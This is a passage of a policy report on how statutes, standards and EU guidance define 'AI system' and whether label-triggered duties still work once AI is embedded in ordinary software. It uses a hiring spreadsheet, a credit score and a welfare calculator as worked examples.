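# When AI becomes part of ordinary software: do rules triggered by the label "AI system" still work?

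## How a definition of AI switches legal duties on

Laws, technical standards and commercial contracts now attach many duties to artificial intelligence by name. A company that sells or uses an "AI system" may have to assess its risks, tell people that it is in use, or keep records of how it behaves, while a company doing the same job with other software may have none of these duties. A duty has a *label trigger* if it applies because a product meets a written definition of "AI" or "AI system".

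A label trigger is fairly easy to apply when AI is a separate product, like a face-recognition camera or a chatbot with its own website. It is harder to apply to *embedded AI*, meaning an AI component inside a product whose main purpose is something else, such as a word processor or an accounting package. If one such component makes the whole product an AI system, a rule that lawmakers wrote for a few unusual products may apply to most of the software in an office. Otherwise, the rule may miss tools that people use to make decisions.

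Lawmakers can also impose duties without using the label "AI system". Under a *decision trigger*, a duty applies when someone uses software to make or influence a certain kind of decision about people, such as whom to hire. Under a *capability trigger*, a duty applies based on what a model can do, or on a proxy for that, such as the amount of computation used to train it.

### Models, components and systems

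A *model* is the trained part of an AI product. It is a large file of numbers, set by training on example data, that turns an input into an output. It does nothing until a program loads it, feeds it text or figures, and uses the result. A *component* is a part of a larger product that does one job, and an AI component relies on a model to do that job. A *system* is the working whole that a person uses, including the screens, the stored data and the ordinary code around the model.

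Microsoft's office software contains a model, a component and a system. In September 2025, Microsoft began adding an assistant called Copilot Chat to a side pane in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote, while also moving users to the GPT-5 model (Patton, 2025, *Copilot Chat comes to the Microsoft 365 apps*). GPT-5 is the model and the side pane is the component. The system could be the pane, Excel or the whole office suite. Each of these is a working whole of some kind, so engineering doesn't settle which one is the system. A rule about "AI systems" therefore has to set the boundary itself or leave it to a court.

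### A spreadsheet before and after an update

Suppose a hiring manager at a large company has 200 applicants for one job. She ranks them in a spreadsheet with a formula she wrote: two points for each year of experience, fifteen for a professional certificate, and minus five for a gap in employment of more than a year. Anyone who opens the file can read the formula. Then a routine update adds a pane beside the spreadsheet with an option to have an assistant rank the applicants. The assistant reads the file and proposes an order. She changes the position of two names, then invites the top ten to interview. She has not bought any new software, and she is making the same decision in the same program as before.

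The manager is invented, but the details of her update match Copilot Chat, except that the real assistant ranks things only when asked. Copilot Chat came at no additional cost to Microsoft 365 users and tailored its answers to the open file, according to Patton. Microsoft (2025) told administrators that they needed to do nothing unless they had disabled "pinning", a setting that governs how the assistant appears. Home users had received Copilot that January, when Microsoft (2025) added it to consumer subscriptions, raised the US price by $3 a month and promised a setting to turn the assistant off.

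In spring 2026 Microsoft withdrew the assistant from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote for its largest customers unless they paid $30 per user per month. Customers with fewer than 2,000 users kept a version that slowed down at busy times, according to Barry's *Microsoft Pulls Free Copilot. Here's What Happens Next*. Drexel University's *Copilot Chat change in Office Apps* dates the removal there to April 15. A large employer without the paid license could therefore have gained an AI component in its spreadsheets one autumn and lost it the next spring without choosing either change. Whether the software contains an AI component can also vary between users at the same employer, because Microsoft releases Copilot features to some of an organization's users before the rest.

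### The five parts of a rule

Whether a legal duty applies depends on more than the definition of AI. A made-up rule might read: *an employer that uses an AI system to rank or select job applicants must tell each applicant beforehand; tools that only do clerical work are exempt.* This rule has the five parts found in most rules triggered by the label "AI system", though real drafters often combine some of them.

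| Part | What it settles | In the made-up hiring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as AI | Software that produces its output with a trained model |
| Regulated unit | What the rule applies to: a model, a feature, a whole product, a use or a company | A "system", with no word on where one system ends |
| Exclusion | What drops out although the rule would otherwise cover it | Tools that only do clerical work |
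| Second filter | What else must be true once the definition is met | The employer uses the system to rank or select applicants |
| Duty | What someone must then do | Tell each applicant beforehand |

Definitions tend to get the attention, partly because they come first. The chapter of the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, for example, opens with a section headed "Definitions". In use, though, the first step is to fix the regulated unit, because every other test needs something to apply to. Call that unit *u*. The duty then applies if

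*u* meets the definition **and** *u* falls under no exclusion **and** *u* passes the second filter.

The duty applies only if the software meets every test. When the manager ranks applicants with her own spreadsheet formula and no assistant, the software doesn't meet the definition, because it only does the arithmetic she typed in. Her applicants get no notice, even though the ranking decides who gets an interview. Once the assistant proposes the order, the software meets the definition and passes the second filter. The employer might still argue that sorting a list is clerical work, but that argument seems weak when the order determines who is selected.

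Now suppose the spreadsheet program includes the assistant, but the manager ignores it and keeps using her formula. If the regulated unit is the whole program, she is using software that contains a model to rank people, so she must tell 200 applicants about an AI system even though the assistant had no part in their ranking. If the unit is the assistant alone, she never used it to rank anyone and doesn't have to tell them anything. The definition and the facts are the same in both readings, so whether she has a duty depends only on which unit is regulated.

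She could also ask the assistant for a better formula, then score everyone with it. The criteria would then come from a model, although no model is running when the spreadsheet ranks the applicants. The made-up rule does not clearly include or exclude this case.

A very broad definition with a strict second filter may cover fewer products than a narrow definition with no filter, so a reader who studies only the definition can badly misjudge a rule's reach.

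### Two kinds of error and three outcomes

A rule triggered by the label "AI" uses that label as a stand-in for some risk, such as applicants being rejected unfairly by a process that nobody can explain. This is defensible because an inspector can usually check whether a program contains a trained model more easily than whether it treats people fairly, and a developer can check for a model before anyone is harmed.

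A rule that uses a stand-in for a risk can be *over-inclusive*, covering things that don't pose the risk, *under-inclusive*, missing things that do, or both. Without its second filter, the hiring rule would be over-inclusive, because it would cover an assistant that only corrects the spelling in a job advertisement. The rule may be under-inclusive if it misses the manager's own formula, which uses no model but takes five points from everyone who left work for over a year to raise a child or recover from an illness.

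We can count a rule's errors only after settling what the rule is for. If the target was hidden reasoning, a defender of the label can fairly justify leaving the formula out because it is open to inspection. But if the target was unfair rejection, the formula belongs in *R* and the rule misses it.

Redrafting the definition to fix one error often creates the other. A definition broad enough to cover the manager's formula would also cover a great many ordinary spreadsheets. Excluding spell-checkers may also exclude the assistant that ranks people, since the same model can do both jobs.

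As AI components spread, a label trigger can end up in one of three conditions:

- **It covers nearly everything.** This happens if one component makes the whole product an AI system and no second filter narrows the result. Each new AI feature then brings another ordinary program under the rule, and the label stops separating risky products from harmless ones.
- **It covers almost nothing.** Exclusions for ordinary software or minor features can have this effect once most AI arrives inside ordinary software as a minor feature. So can a habit of calling something "AI" only while it is new.
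- **It drifts.** *Drift* is a change in what a rule covers while its text stays the same. Coverage can move up or down, or up and then down again, as it would have done for a large employer's copy of Excel between September 2025 and the following spring.

### How common embedded AI already is

The best regular count of AI use in American business comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses and publishes new results every two weeks. In writing its survey question, the Bureau faced the same drafting problem as a legislator. It first asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was meant for substantial uses and left out simple tasks like drafting emails. It therefore excluded much of what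 an assistant in office software does.

In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% of firms to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the rise to firms now reporting AI in marketing, administration and finance, which the old question had missed, rather than to a surge in real use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, Federal Reserve, 2026) found that the new wording raised the reported rate by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing.

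The wording then stayed fixed for almost a year, while the rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census figures collected in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. Eleven months of adoption added 7.3 percentage points, about as many as the change in wording had added at once.

In October 2026 the Bureau reworded the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order, as Willison (2026) noted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The count changed little this time, and the next two readings in Kent Applied's table are 24.2% and 25.0%. Changing the technology's name moved the count far less than changing the phrase about where a business uses it. This is a weak test, though, because the new question also states that SI used to be called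 AI and includes new examples.

The choice of unit matters even more. Allen gives three figures for late 2025: 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) in their jobs, and 78% of the labor force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. Allen attributes most of the spread to who was sampled and what was counted, since most firms are tiny while most employees work for large ones. But firm size can't explain the whole gap. When Bonney and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census answers by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the 18% rose only to 32%. The 78% comes from a separate survey of senior executives, and some of the remaining gap is probably due to how that survey asked its questions and who answered them.

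Bonney and colleagues also found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes without the firm having formally adopted it. The hiring manager could easily be one of those workers. Her employer might then, in good faith, answer "no" to both the Census Bureau and a regulator.

Spending on AI is no easier to trace than its use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* proposes that the Census Bureau ask firms to report their AI spending separately from software. A firm whose office subscription includes an AI assistant at no extra charge would have trouble working out what to report.

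People also miss AI that they use every day, even though 96% of US adults have heard or read at least a little about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). El.kz's *Nine in 10 Americans use AI on their phone* (2026) reprints figures from a Talker Research poll of 2,000 adults for the phone maker Samsung. In that poll, 51% did not think they used AI on their phones, but 86% reported using at least some features from a list daily. Samsung uses AI features to sell its phones, and the list was generous, since it included weather alerts, autocorrect and automatic screen brightness. An engineer can build automatic brightness with a trained model or with a light sensor and fixed instructions, and the phone's owner would see no difference. The number of respondents who were using AI therefore depends on the definition.

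## How statutes and technical standards define AI

A phone that dims its screen using a light sensor and a few fixed instructions is arguably an AI system under an international technical standard, but almost certainly not under Vietnam's new AI law. Drafters can define AI using four kinds of test: technique (how engineers built the program), behavior (such as whether it adapts or runs without supervision), likeness to human thinking, and type of output (such as a prediction or a decision). Most definitions combine several of these.

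### Where the definitions come from

The most influential definition comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD adopted it in 2019 as part of its AI Principles, which are recommendations to governments, and revised it in 2023. The OECD explained that a definition shared by all governments would let their rules work together across borders. The European Union based Article 3(1) of its AI Act on the revised text.

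Two technical documents also define AI, though neither carries a penalty. The standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is a vocabulary for people who write other standards, policies and contracts. NIST, the US federal standards institute, defines an AI system in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations.

The US Congress has enacted at least two definitions of AI. One is in section 238(g) of the defense act for fiscal 2019. Section 238 told the Pentagon to develop AI and move it into operational use (Inside Global Tech, 2018). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), the definition applied only to that section, which also ordered the Secretary of Defense to produce another definition by August 2019. In January 2021, Congress adopted a different definition,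 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), for a national research program.

Newer definitions appear in South Korean and Vietnamese laws that bind private companies. South Korea's act, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), took effect on January 22, 2026. Cooley (2026) reports that it applies to businesses that develop AI and to those that build it into their products. Vietnam's law took effect on March 1, 2026, and the government portal published it in English as *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026).

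| Definition | What it turns on | Other elements | What the document uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, revised 2023 | Behavior (the system infers how to produce its output) and output | Objectives may be explicit or implicit; autonomy and adaptiveness vary | A shared base for national policies |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Output | People define the objectives | Vocabulary |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Output | Objectives can come from any source | Voluntary risk management |
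| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), 2021 | Output and technique (automated analysis builds a model) | People define the objectives | A research program; executive orders later borrowed it |
| Section 238(g), 2018 | Any one of five descriptions, based on behavior, human likeness or technique | None | The Pentagon's AI program |
| South Korea, in force 2026 | Human likeness, inference and output | Various levels of autonomy and adaptability | Duties on businesses, with fines |
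| Vietnam, in force 2026 | Human likeness, inference, output and behavior (the system adapts itself) | Objectives may be explicit or implicit | Duties on businesses, with inspections and suspensions |

None of the seven fixes where a system ends, though another US definition reaches software that uses AI "in whole or in part".

### What each element adds

Every definition in the table except section 238(g) lists types of output, but these lists exclude very little. A thermostat outputs a decision when it turns on the boiler, and its owner set the objective. The definition in ISO/IEC 22989 contains almost nothing else that would exclude a thermostat. Under a note to the definition, an AI system *can* use techniques "related to artificial intelligence" but does not have to. The standard then defines artificial intelligence as research and development concerning AI systems, which makes the two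 definitions circular.

The lists of outputs also go out of date. In 2023 the OECD added "content" to its list to make clear that generative AI was covered, although it considered content technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It also dropped the requirement that people define the objectives, because a model like ChatGPT acquires some of its objectives by imitating human writing. The U.S. Code, like the OECD's 2019 text, still requires human-defined objectives and leaves "content" off its list. Its list also lacks the words "such as", so it covers a chatbot's poem only if the poem counts as one of the listed outputs, for example as a prediction because it is a long series of predicted words.

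A definition excludes more software when it specifies the technique a program must use. Under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), AI systems perceive environments and then "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner". That comes closer than anything else in the table to requiring machine learning, in which a program derives its own model from data. But the sentence describing what AI systems do follows a broad definition that is complete without it. A lawyer could argue either that a program must do everything the sentence describes to qualify or that the sentence is only background.

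The OECD defines *inference* broadly, as computing an output by passing an input through one or more models. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a model as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a process or of data, which could include a list of rules written by a person. The OECD also counts as AI both machine learning and "knowledge-based approaches", which are programs built on facts and rules supplied by people.

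Definitions based on human likeness have a different problem, which is that they can cover very simple devices. South Korea defines AI as the "electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", with learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and language as examples. Mental arithmetic is a human intellectual ability, so this wording could cover pocket calculators, which have done arithmetic electronically for half a century. The Korean definition of an AI *system* is narrower because it adds inference and "various levels of autonomy and adaptability".

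Under Section 238(g), human likeness is one of several ways a system can qualify as AI. A system qualifies if it performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or if it can learn from data. It also qualifies if it solves tasks that need human-like perception or cognition, if it was designed to think or act like a human, or if it was designed to "act rationally". A further description covers sets of techniques, including machine learning. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* describes this as a choice of comprehensiveness over precision. That seems right, because anyone who wants to show that a program is not AI has to show that it fits none of the five descriptions.

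Autonomy and adaptation are the elements most likely to confuse readers, because similar wording has different effects in different texts. Under the OECD definition, AI systems "vary" in both, so a system that never adapts still qualifies. Vietnam's law appears to turn adaptation into a condition. In the official English text, an AI system must "have self-adaptation ability after deployment", and Baker McKenzie (2026) reads the law the same way. Vietnam Law Magazine prints the Vietnamese original, which also presents self-adaptation as a capability rather than something that varies.

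ISO/IEC 22989 defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention or oversight. Hardly any commercial product is meant to do that, and the standard's note on AI systems refers to levels of *automation* instead. A Korean court that applied the ISO/IEC meaning to the statute's "levels of autonomy" could greatly narrow the law's scope, unless it held that zero autonomy counts as a level.

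### Four programs, seven definitions

These differences are easier to judge with something to classify. Suppose a regulator has four programs on the desk:

- **A spam filter.** Engineers trained it on messages that users had marked as junk, and it goes on learning from new marks.
- **An eligibility calculator.** A programmer typed in the rules for a welfare benefit, such as an income limit for each size of household. The program applies them and answers "eligible" or "not eligible".
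- **A credit score.** A bank fitted a logistic regression to its records of past loans, then froze the result.
- **A chatbot.** It runs on a large neural network whose trained model stays the same after release.

Logistic regression is an old statistical method that turns facts about a person into a probability. With two facts, the number of missed payments *m* and the years in the current job *y*, the bank's formula for the probability *p* of default might be

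*z* = −2 + 0.8*m* − 0.05*y*, and *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

An applicant with three missed payments and ten years in the job has *z* = −0.1, which gives a probability of about 47.5%. A computer chose the three fixed numbers by searching for the values that best fit the past loans. A clerk could do the remaining arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

| Definition | Spam filter | Eligibility calculator | Credit score | Chatbot |
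|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Yes | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes |
| NIST framework | Yes | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Yes | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Section 238(g) | Yes | Arguable | Probably | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Arguable | Probably | Yes |
| Vietnam | Yes, while it keeps learning | No | No, read literally | Doubtful |

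These answers are based only on the definitions' wording, and guidance from a regulator could change several of them. Still, the spam filter is the only program that all seven definitions clearly cover, and few people would consider it a priority for regulation.

The definitions differ most on the eligibility calculator, even though a mistake in it could leave a family without money for food. One argument for including it is that ISO/IEC 22989 treats an *expert system*, which infers answers from knowledge supplied by human specialists, as a kind of AI system. A program with four hundred interlocking benefit rules closely resembles an expert system, while one with three rules looks like arithmetic. No definition in the table sets a number of rules that separates the two.

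The fitted credit score probably counts as AI under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) because automated analysis produced the model. If a committee of loan officers had chosen the same coefficients (−2, 0.8 and −0.05), the score probably wouldn't count, even though the bank would run identical code and turn down the same people. An inspector who had only the finished program couldn't tell which version it was.

It is unclear whether the definition in Vietnam's law covers most chatbots. A chatbot whose model is frozen doesn't obviously adapt itself after deployment, though a feature that remembers a user's preferences might be enough. But Article 11 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and that duty makes little sense if most chatbots fall outside the definition. Vietnamese officials will therefore probably read self-adaptation loosely, which would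 bring the frozen credit score back under the law as well. According to Baker McKenzie, the government still has to clarify the law's vague points.

### How much precision a definition needs

How much harm a vague definition of AI causes depends on the consequences of the classification. Two engineers who disagree over whether ISO/IEC 22989 covers a thermostat can add a footnote to their own document and continue working. In a research program, a loose definition may even help, since it lets an agency fund work that nobody foresaw.

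Japan and South Korea both define AI by reference to human thinking, but the definition has greater consequences for companies in South Korea. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) covers technology that substitutes for human "cognition, inference and judgement". The act, which is meant to promote AI, requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, but none of its 28 articles sets a penalty. A Japanese company therefore has little reason to care whether its eligibility calculator counts as AI. A Korean company can face fines or other penalties for failing to disclose its use of AI, appoint a domestic representative or obey a corrective order, according to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025).

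A definition can also cause problems when it is reused in a different kind of document. Congress wrote the definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) to coordinate research. The 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, applied it to a much wider set of federal actions. The writer Zvi, in *On the Executive Order*, called this the order's big mistake because the definition risked covering things the order should leave alone and missing systems it was meant to cover. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI leadership used the same definition, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. That order mostly told officials to write a plan and review earlier policies, so the wording mattered less.

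### Schuett's case against defining AI at all

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett doubts that any definition of AI could be drafted well enough for regulation. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), he argued that lawmakers should not use the term AI to decide what a regulation covers. He later revised the paper to include the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI Act.

Schuett starts from six requirements for a legal definition. It must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive. It must be precise, so that a case clearly falls inside or outside it, and understandable to people without expert knowledge. It should be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

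Schuett derives the first four requirements from higher law and from the general aim that rules should work. EU legislation must be proportionate and must let people know their obligations. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute can be void if ordinary people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Practicability and flexibility have weaker support, since he bases them only on good legislative practice.

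He then surveys definitions by computer scientists, legal scholars and governments, and finds that they fail the most important tests. They are over-inclusive because they cover harmless systems such as game-playing programs. Some are also under-inclusive. If AI means the ability to achieve goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians might not count, although it is more dangerous than one that can. The definitions are also vague because many define "intelligence" by comparison with human intelligence, whose meaning is itself disputed.

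Schuett instead wants lawmakers to start with the risk they want to reduce and name its causes. He sorts these causes into technical approaches (how the system was made), applications (what people use it for, such as facial recognition) and capabilities (what it can do, such as physically handling objects). One technical approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. His capabilities also include making decisions with legal effects, which this report classes as a decision trigger. He grades each category against the same six requirements.

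| Requirement | Definitions of AI | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Not under-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Understandable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Practicable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Flexible | Meets | Unknown | Debatable | Meets |

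He argues that each alternative does better than "AI", but by his own grades, none meets every requirement and all miss some cases they should catch. He therefore recommends combining them, for example in a rule for police facial recognition systems that use supervised learning (training on examples that people have labeled).

Schuett's criticism of existing definitions is partly out of date and partly unfair to the better ones. The charge of vagueness applies most to definitions based on human likeness, and it is still relevant because South Korea and Vietnam have since enacted new definitions of this kind. But the OECD definition doesn't mention human intelligence, and it would cover the car that misses pedestrians, because the car still produces predictions and decisions. The charge of over-inclusion is stronger, because the definitions based on output covered all four programs in the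 four-program test.

Each condition in the combined rule excludes some harmless systems, but it also gives suppliers another way to avoid the rule. If a police force bought a face-recognition system trained without labels, the rule would not apply, although the people being identified would face much the same risk. The technical vocabulary also goes out of date. A 2025 draft amendment from ISO/IEC adds self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data itself, to a vocabulary that was only three years old. Schuett sensibly graded the flexibility of technical approaches as unknown.

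### The reply: define broadly, then filter

Renda and Engler (2023) defended a broad definition in *What's in a Name?*, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. They argue mainly that meeting the definition of AI doesn't by itself bring the heavy duties. The EU proposal also had a list of techniques and a classification by risk, and the European Commission expected fewer than 10% of AI systems to count as high-risk. This weakens much of Schuett's complaint about over-inclusion, because he judges the definition as if it alone decided what the law covers. *The EU AI Act and the Normative Challenge to Regulate Emerging Technologies*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, goes further and argues that, with such detailed risk categories, the definition hardly matters.

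Renda and Engler also argue that a narrow definition of AI would leave out software that causes harm. Researchers have documented racial and gender bias in computer programs going back to the 1970s, before modern machine learning. Even a very simple automated process can harm someone if their file contains an error. A simple regression is as opaque as a neural network to someone refused a loan if nobody explains it.

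Their other strong argument is that a developer could avoid a law covering only machine learning by training a model and then translating it into step-by-step code. This can take little work, as with the credit score, where the whole model is three numbers and a line of arithmetic. The possibility of translation also weakens Schuett's view that anyone can easily tell which technical approach a system uses. The developer may be able to tell, knowing where the numbers came from, but an outsider looking at the finished product can't do so easily. It is harder still when a product mixes trained models with hand-written rules.

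If a strict filter follows the definition, it makes sense to define AI too broadly rather than too narrowly, because the filter can't bring back a program that the definition has left out, such as the eligibility calculator.

The reply works less well when some duties apply before a system's risk has been classified. Article 10 of Vietnam's law requires every provider to classify its AI systems by risk before putting them into use, so a company must classify even a low-risk spam filter. Doing that once takes little work, but a company with AI in hundreds of minor features would have to do it hundreds of times, or work out which features belong to one system. Renda and Engler themselves concede that a risk classification can be too broad or ambiguous. They suggest that an EU office for AI should work with specialist regulators to specify the risky techniques and uses in each field, which would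 move much of the drafting from legislators to officials.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, wants a narrower definition. It objects that South Korea's definition could cover statistical models in spreadsheets, and that "autonomy" and "adaptability" have no clear technical meaning. Its proposed replacement covers only systems that use machine learning and rely on "parameters unknown to the provider or user". Parameters are the numbers set during training, such as the bank's −2, 0.8 and −0.05.

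This would exclude the eligibility calculator, as ITIF presumably intends, but a narrower definition can be just as vague as a broad one. The bank knows the credit score's three parameters and the loan applicant doesn't, so whether the score is covered depends on what "or" means and on whether the applicant is a "user". The chatbot's provider has every parameter in a file, so the chatbot is clearly covered only if "unknown" means "not understood", and then someone has to decide how much understanding is enough.

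Schuett and his critics Renda and Engler would all aim the heaviest duties at particular uses, and they differ mainly over whether to keep the term AI. Schuett called the term an "empty shell" in the EU proposal because the proposal's lists of techniques and high-risk applications determined what it covered. Renda and Engler rely on those same lists to narrow the scope of the rules.

Schuett's position is stronger for a law about unfair decisions. If the calculator, the committee's formula and the trained model can all refuse someone unfairly, requiring that the software also be AI mostly creates a way to avoid the law. The label is easier to defend when the risk comes from training itself, such as bias that a model learns from old records, but then the definition should specify learning from data instead of listing outputs.

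Under South Korea's law, legal protection can still depend on whether software counts as AI. The law's list of high-impact areas includes hiring, loan assessments and decisions by public bodies about who qualifies for a service, so a welfare office's eligibility calculator seems to be the kind of software the law is about. Article 34 gives people affected by high-impact AI a claim to protection and an explanation. But if the calculator consists of a few rules written by a programmer, a family refused a benefit could rely on Article 34 only after establishing that those rules are an "AI-based system".

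## The European Union's inference test

A family refused a welfare benefit in the European Union can face the same problem as a family in South Korea. The EU's AI Act treats software that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, but only if the software is an AI system. The EU offers more help than South Korea in deciding whether it is. The Act required the European Commission to write guidelines on the definition, and the Commission published a first version in February 2025 and the final text that July.

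The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), goes through Article 3(1) of the Act phrase by phrase. It is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Companies still have a practical reason to follow it, because the Court has not yet interpreted the definition.

### Seven elements

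Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* has the same definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1). The Commission divides this definition, which is based on the OECD's, into seven elements.

| Element | How the Commission reads it | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Any hardware and software, even quantum or biological computers | Almost nothing |
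| Varying levels of autonomy | Some independence from human involvement | Tools that a person works entirely by hand |
| May adapt after deployment | Optional | Nothing |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals a developer wrote in, or goals one can deduce from the system's behavior | Almost nothing |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Engineers used an AI technique to build it | Most of what falls outside the definition |
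| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Four broad types | Very little |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Includes digital spaces and flows of data | Very little |

The word "may" in the definition makes adaptiveness optional. A credit-scoring model or chatbot that doesn't learn after release can therefore qualify. Vietnam's law, read literally, would exclude such systems.

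The European Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition, but few office programs seem to fail it. A program meets the condition even if a person types in every input, as long as it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. The hiring manager's spreadsheet formula arguably passes, because she wrote the rule but the program calculated which applicant ranked 57th. A drawing program that draws a line wherever the user moves the mouse would probably fail.

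The remaining criterion is inference. In a loose sense, anything that works out an output from an input infers, including a pocket calculator. The Commission avoids this broad reading by stressing the words "infers how to", which it takes to refer to the phase in which engineers build the system. It then asks whether the engineers used a technique that enables inference. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, names two families of such techniques, much as the OECD does: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches".

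The EU definition therefore largely tests how a system was built, although it appears to test what the system does. As under the U.S. Code's definition, whether a credit score counts as AI can depend on whether a computer or a committee chose the numbers used to calculate it.

### Four groups outside the definition

Under Recital 12, the definition should also not cover systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission builds on this limit to describe four groups of software that fall outside the definition, though in some passages it says only that they "may" fall outside it.

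| Group | Examples | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimization | A model that speeds up the simulation of clouds in a weather forecast; software that shares out satellite bandwidth | The learned part improves computing performance and goes no further than "basic data processing" |
| Basic data processing | A database search for last month's customers; a spreadsheet without AI functions; a chart of sales by region | The program follows fixed instructions and never learns, reasons or models |
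| Classical heuristics | A chess program that evaluates positions by built-in rules | The rules come from experience and not from learning on data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average; predicting a stock price as its historical average | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |

These reasons are hard to reconcile. Adaptiveness is supposed to be optional, yet the Commission introduces the four groups by pointing to their limited capacity to "adjust autonomously their output". It cites adaptability again in excluding the chess program. A chatbot with a frozen model can't change its own behavior much either, but the Commission doesn't want to exclude chatbots, since the guidelines give language models as an example of machine learning.

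Some techniques appear both in systems the Commission counts as AI and in systems it excludes. The Commission lists sorting, searching and matching among the operations that a knowledge-based AI system can use to reason, but it excludes databases that sort and filter. It also lists "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques, but it excludes the chess program, which uses a search method called minimax. The program looks ahead through possible moves and assumes that each player will pick the best one available.

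### Old methods and weak performance

Two of the reasons have little to do with how a system works. In paragraph 42, the European Commission suggests that a system may amount to basic data processing if people have used it in an established way "for many years".

The law-firm blog Data Protection Report, writing about the February version, suggests that lawmakers could leave well-known methods alone because the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks nobody fully understands yet. But the same post notes that the Act already has a transition clause for old systems. A system on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply stays outside them until someone substantially modifies it, unless a public authority uses it. Old products therefore don't need an exclusion for old methods. Such an exclusion would mainly benefit new products that use old methods, and people have no long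 experience of being assessed by those products.

How long a type of software has been in use is also a poor guide to whether the Commission treats it as an AI system. The Commission's first example of supervised learning is a spam filter trained on labeled emails, and trained spam filters have been in everyday use since the early 2000s. If long use counted for much, spam filters would be excluded from the definition, and by the 2040s the same argument could be made for excluding chatbots.

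Paragraph 49 excludes systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. Whoever applies that test has to choose a measure of performance, and that choice can determine whether a system is excluded.

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent. A rule that predicts "honest" every time makes 20 mistakes, so it is right 98% of the time. The office instead buys a neural network, which flags 30 claims, 10 of them fraudulent. The network makes 30 mistakes (20 false alarms and 10 missed frauds), so it is right 97% of the time. Because the trivial rule is more accurate, paragraph 49 read literally puts the network outside the Act, even though 20 honest claimants face an investigation. The network would fall within the Act if performance were measured by the number of frauds caught, since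 it catches 10 and the rule catches none.

The Commission surely didn't mean to exempt neural networks that perform poorly. All of its examples are systems that do little more than take an average, and a court could sensibly limit the exclusion to those. But the sentence begins with "All machine-based systems", so a supplier with a weak product could quote it to claim the exemption.

### Does logistic regression count?

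Logistic regression, the method behind the bank's credit score, has caused the most dispute in practice. In paragraph 42, the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimization or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". This could exclude regression itself, or only tools that speed it up, in which case the exclusion would not cover a score produced by regression.

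Data Protection Report leaned toward the first reading and expected the financial industry to welcome it. Lenders commonly use regression to score consumers, and insurers use it to underwrite life and health policies. If the exclusion held, many systems that would otherwise be high-risk would fall outside the Act. Data Protection Report warned, however, that regulators and courts might not follow the guidelines.

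The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, argues for the second reading. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) responded to the February version, but the passages it quotes are the same in the final text. Its main argument has three steps:

1. Paragraph 42 mentions regression only as an example of an optimization method, so it does not exclude regression used for other purposes.
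2. In paragraph 45, the Commission contrasts changes that make a system run better with "adjustments of their decision making models", and only the first kind supports an exclusion.
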